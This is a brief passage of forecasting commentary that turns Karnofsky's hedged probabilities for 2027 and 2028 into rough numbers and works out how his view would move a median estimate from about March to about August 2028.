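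He still puts the probability for 2027 somewhat below 50%, and says he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, assuming nobody slows down. If we guess that this means 45% by the end of 2027 and 75% a year later, his probability rises by 30 points during 2028. Karnofsky's shading would then move the median from about March to about August 2028.
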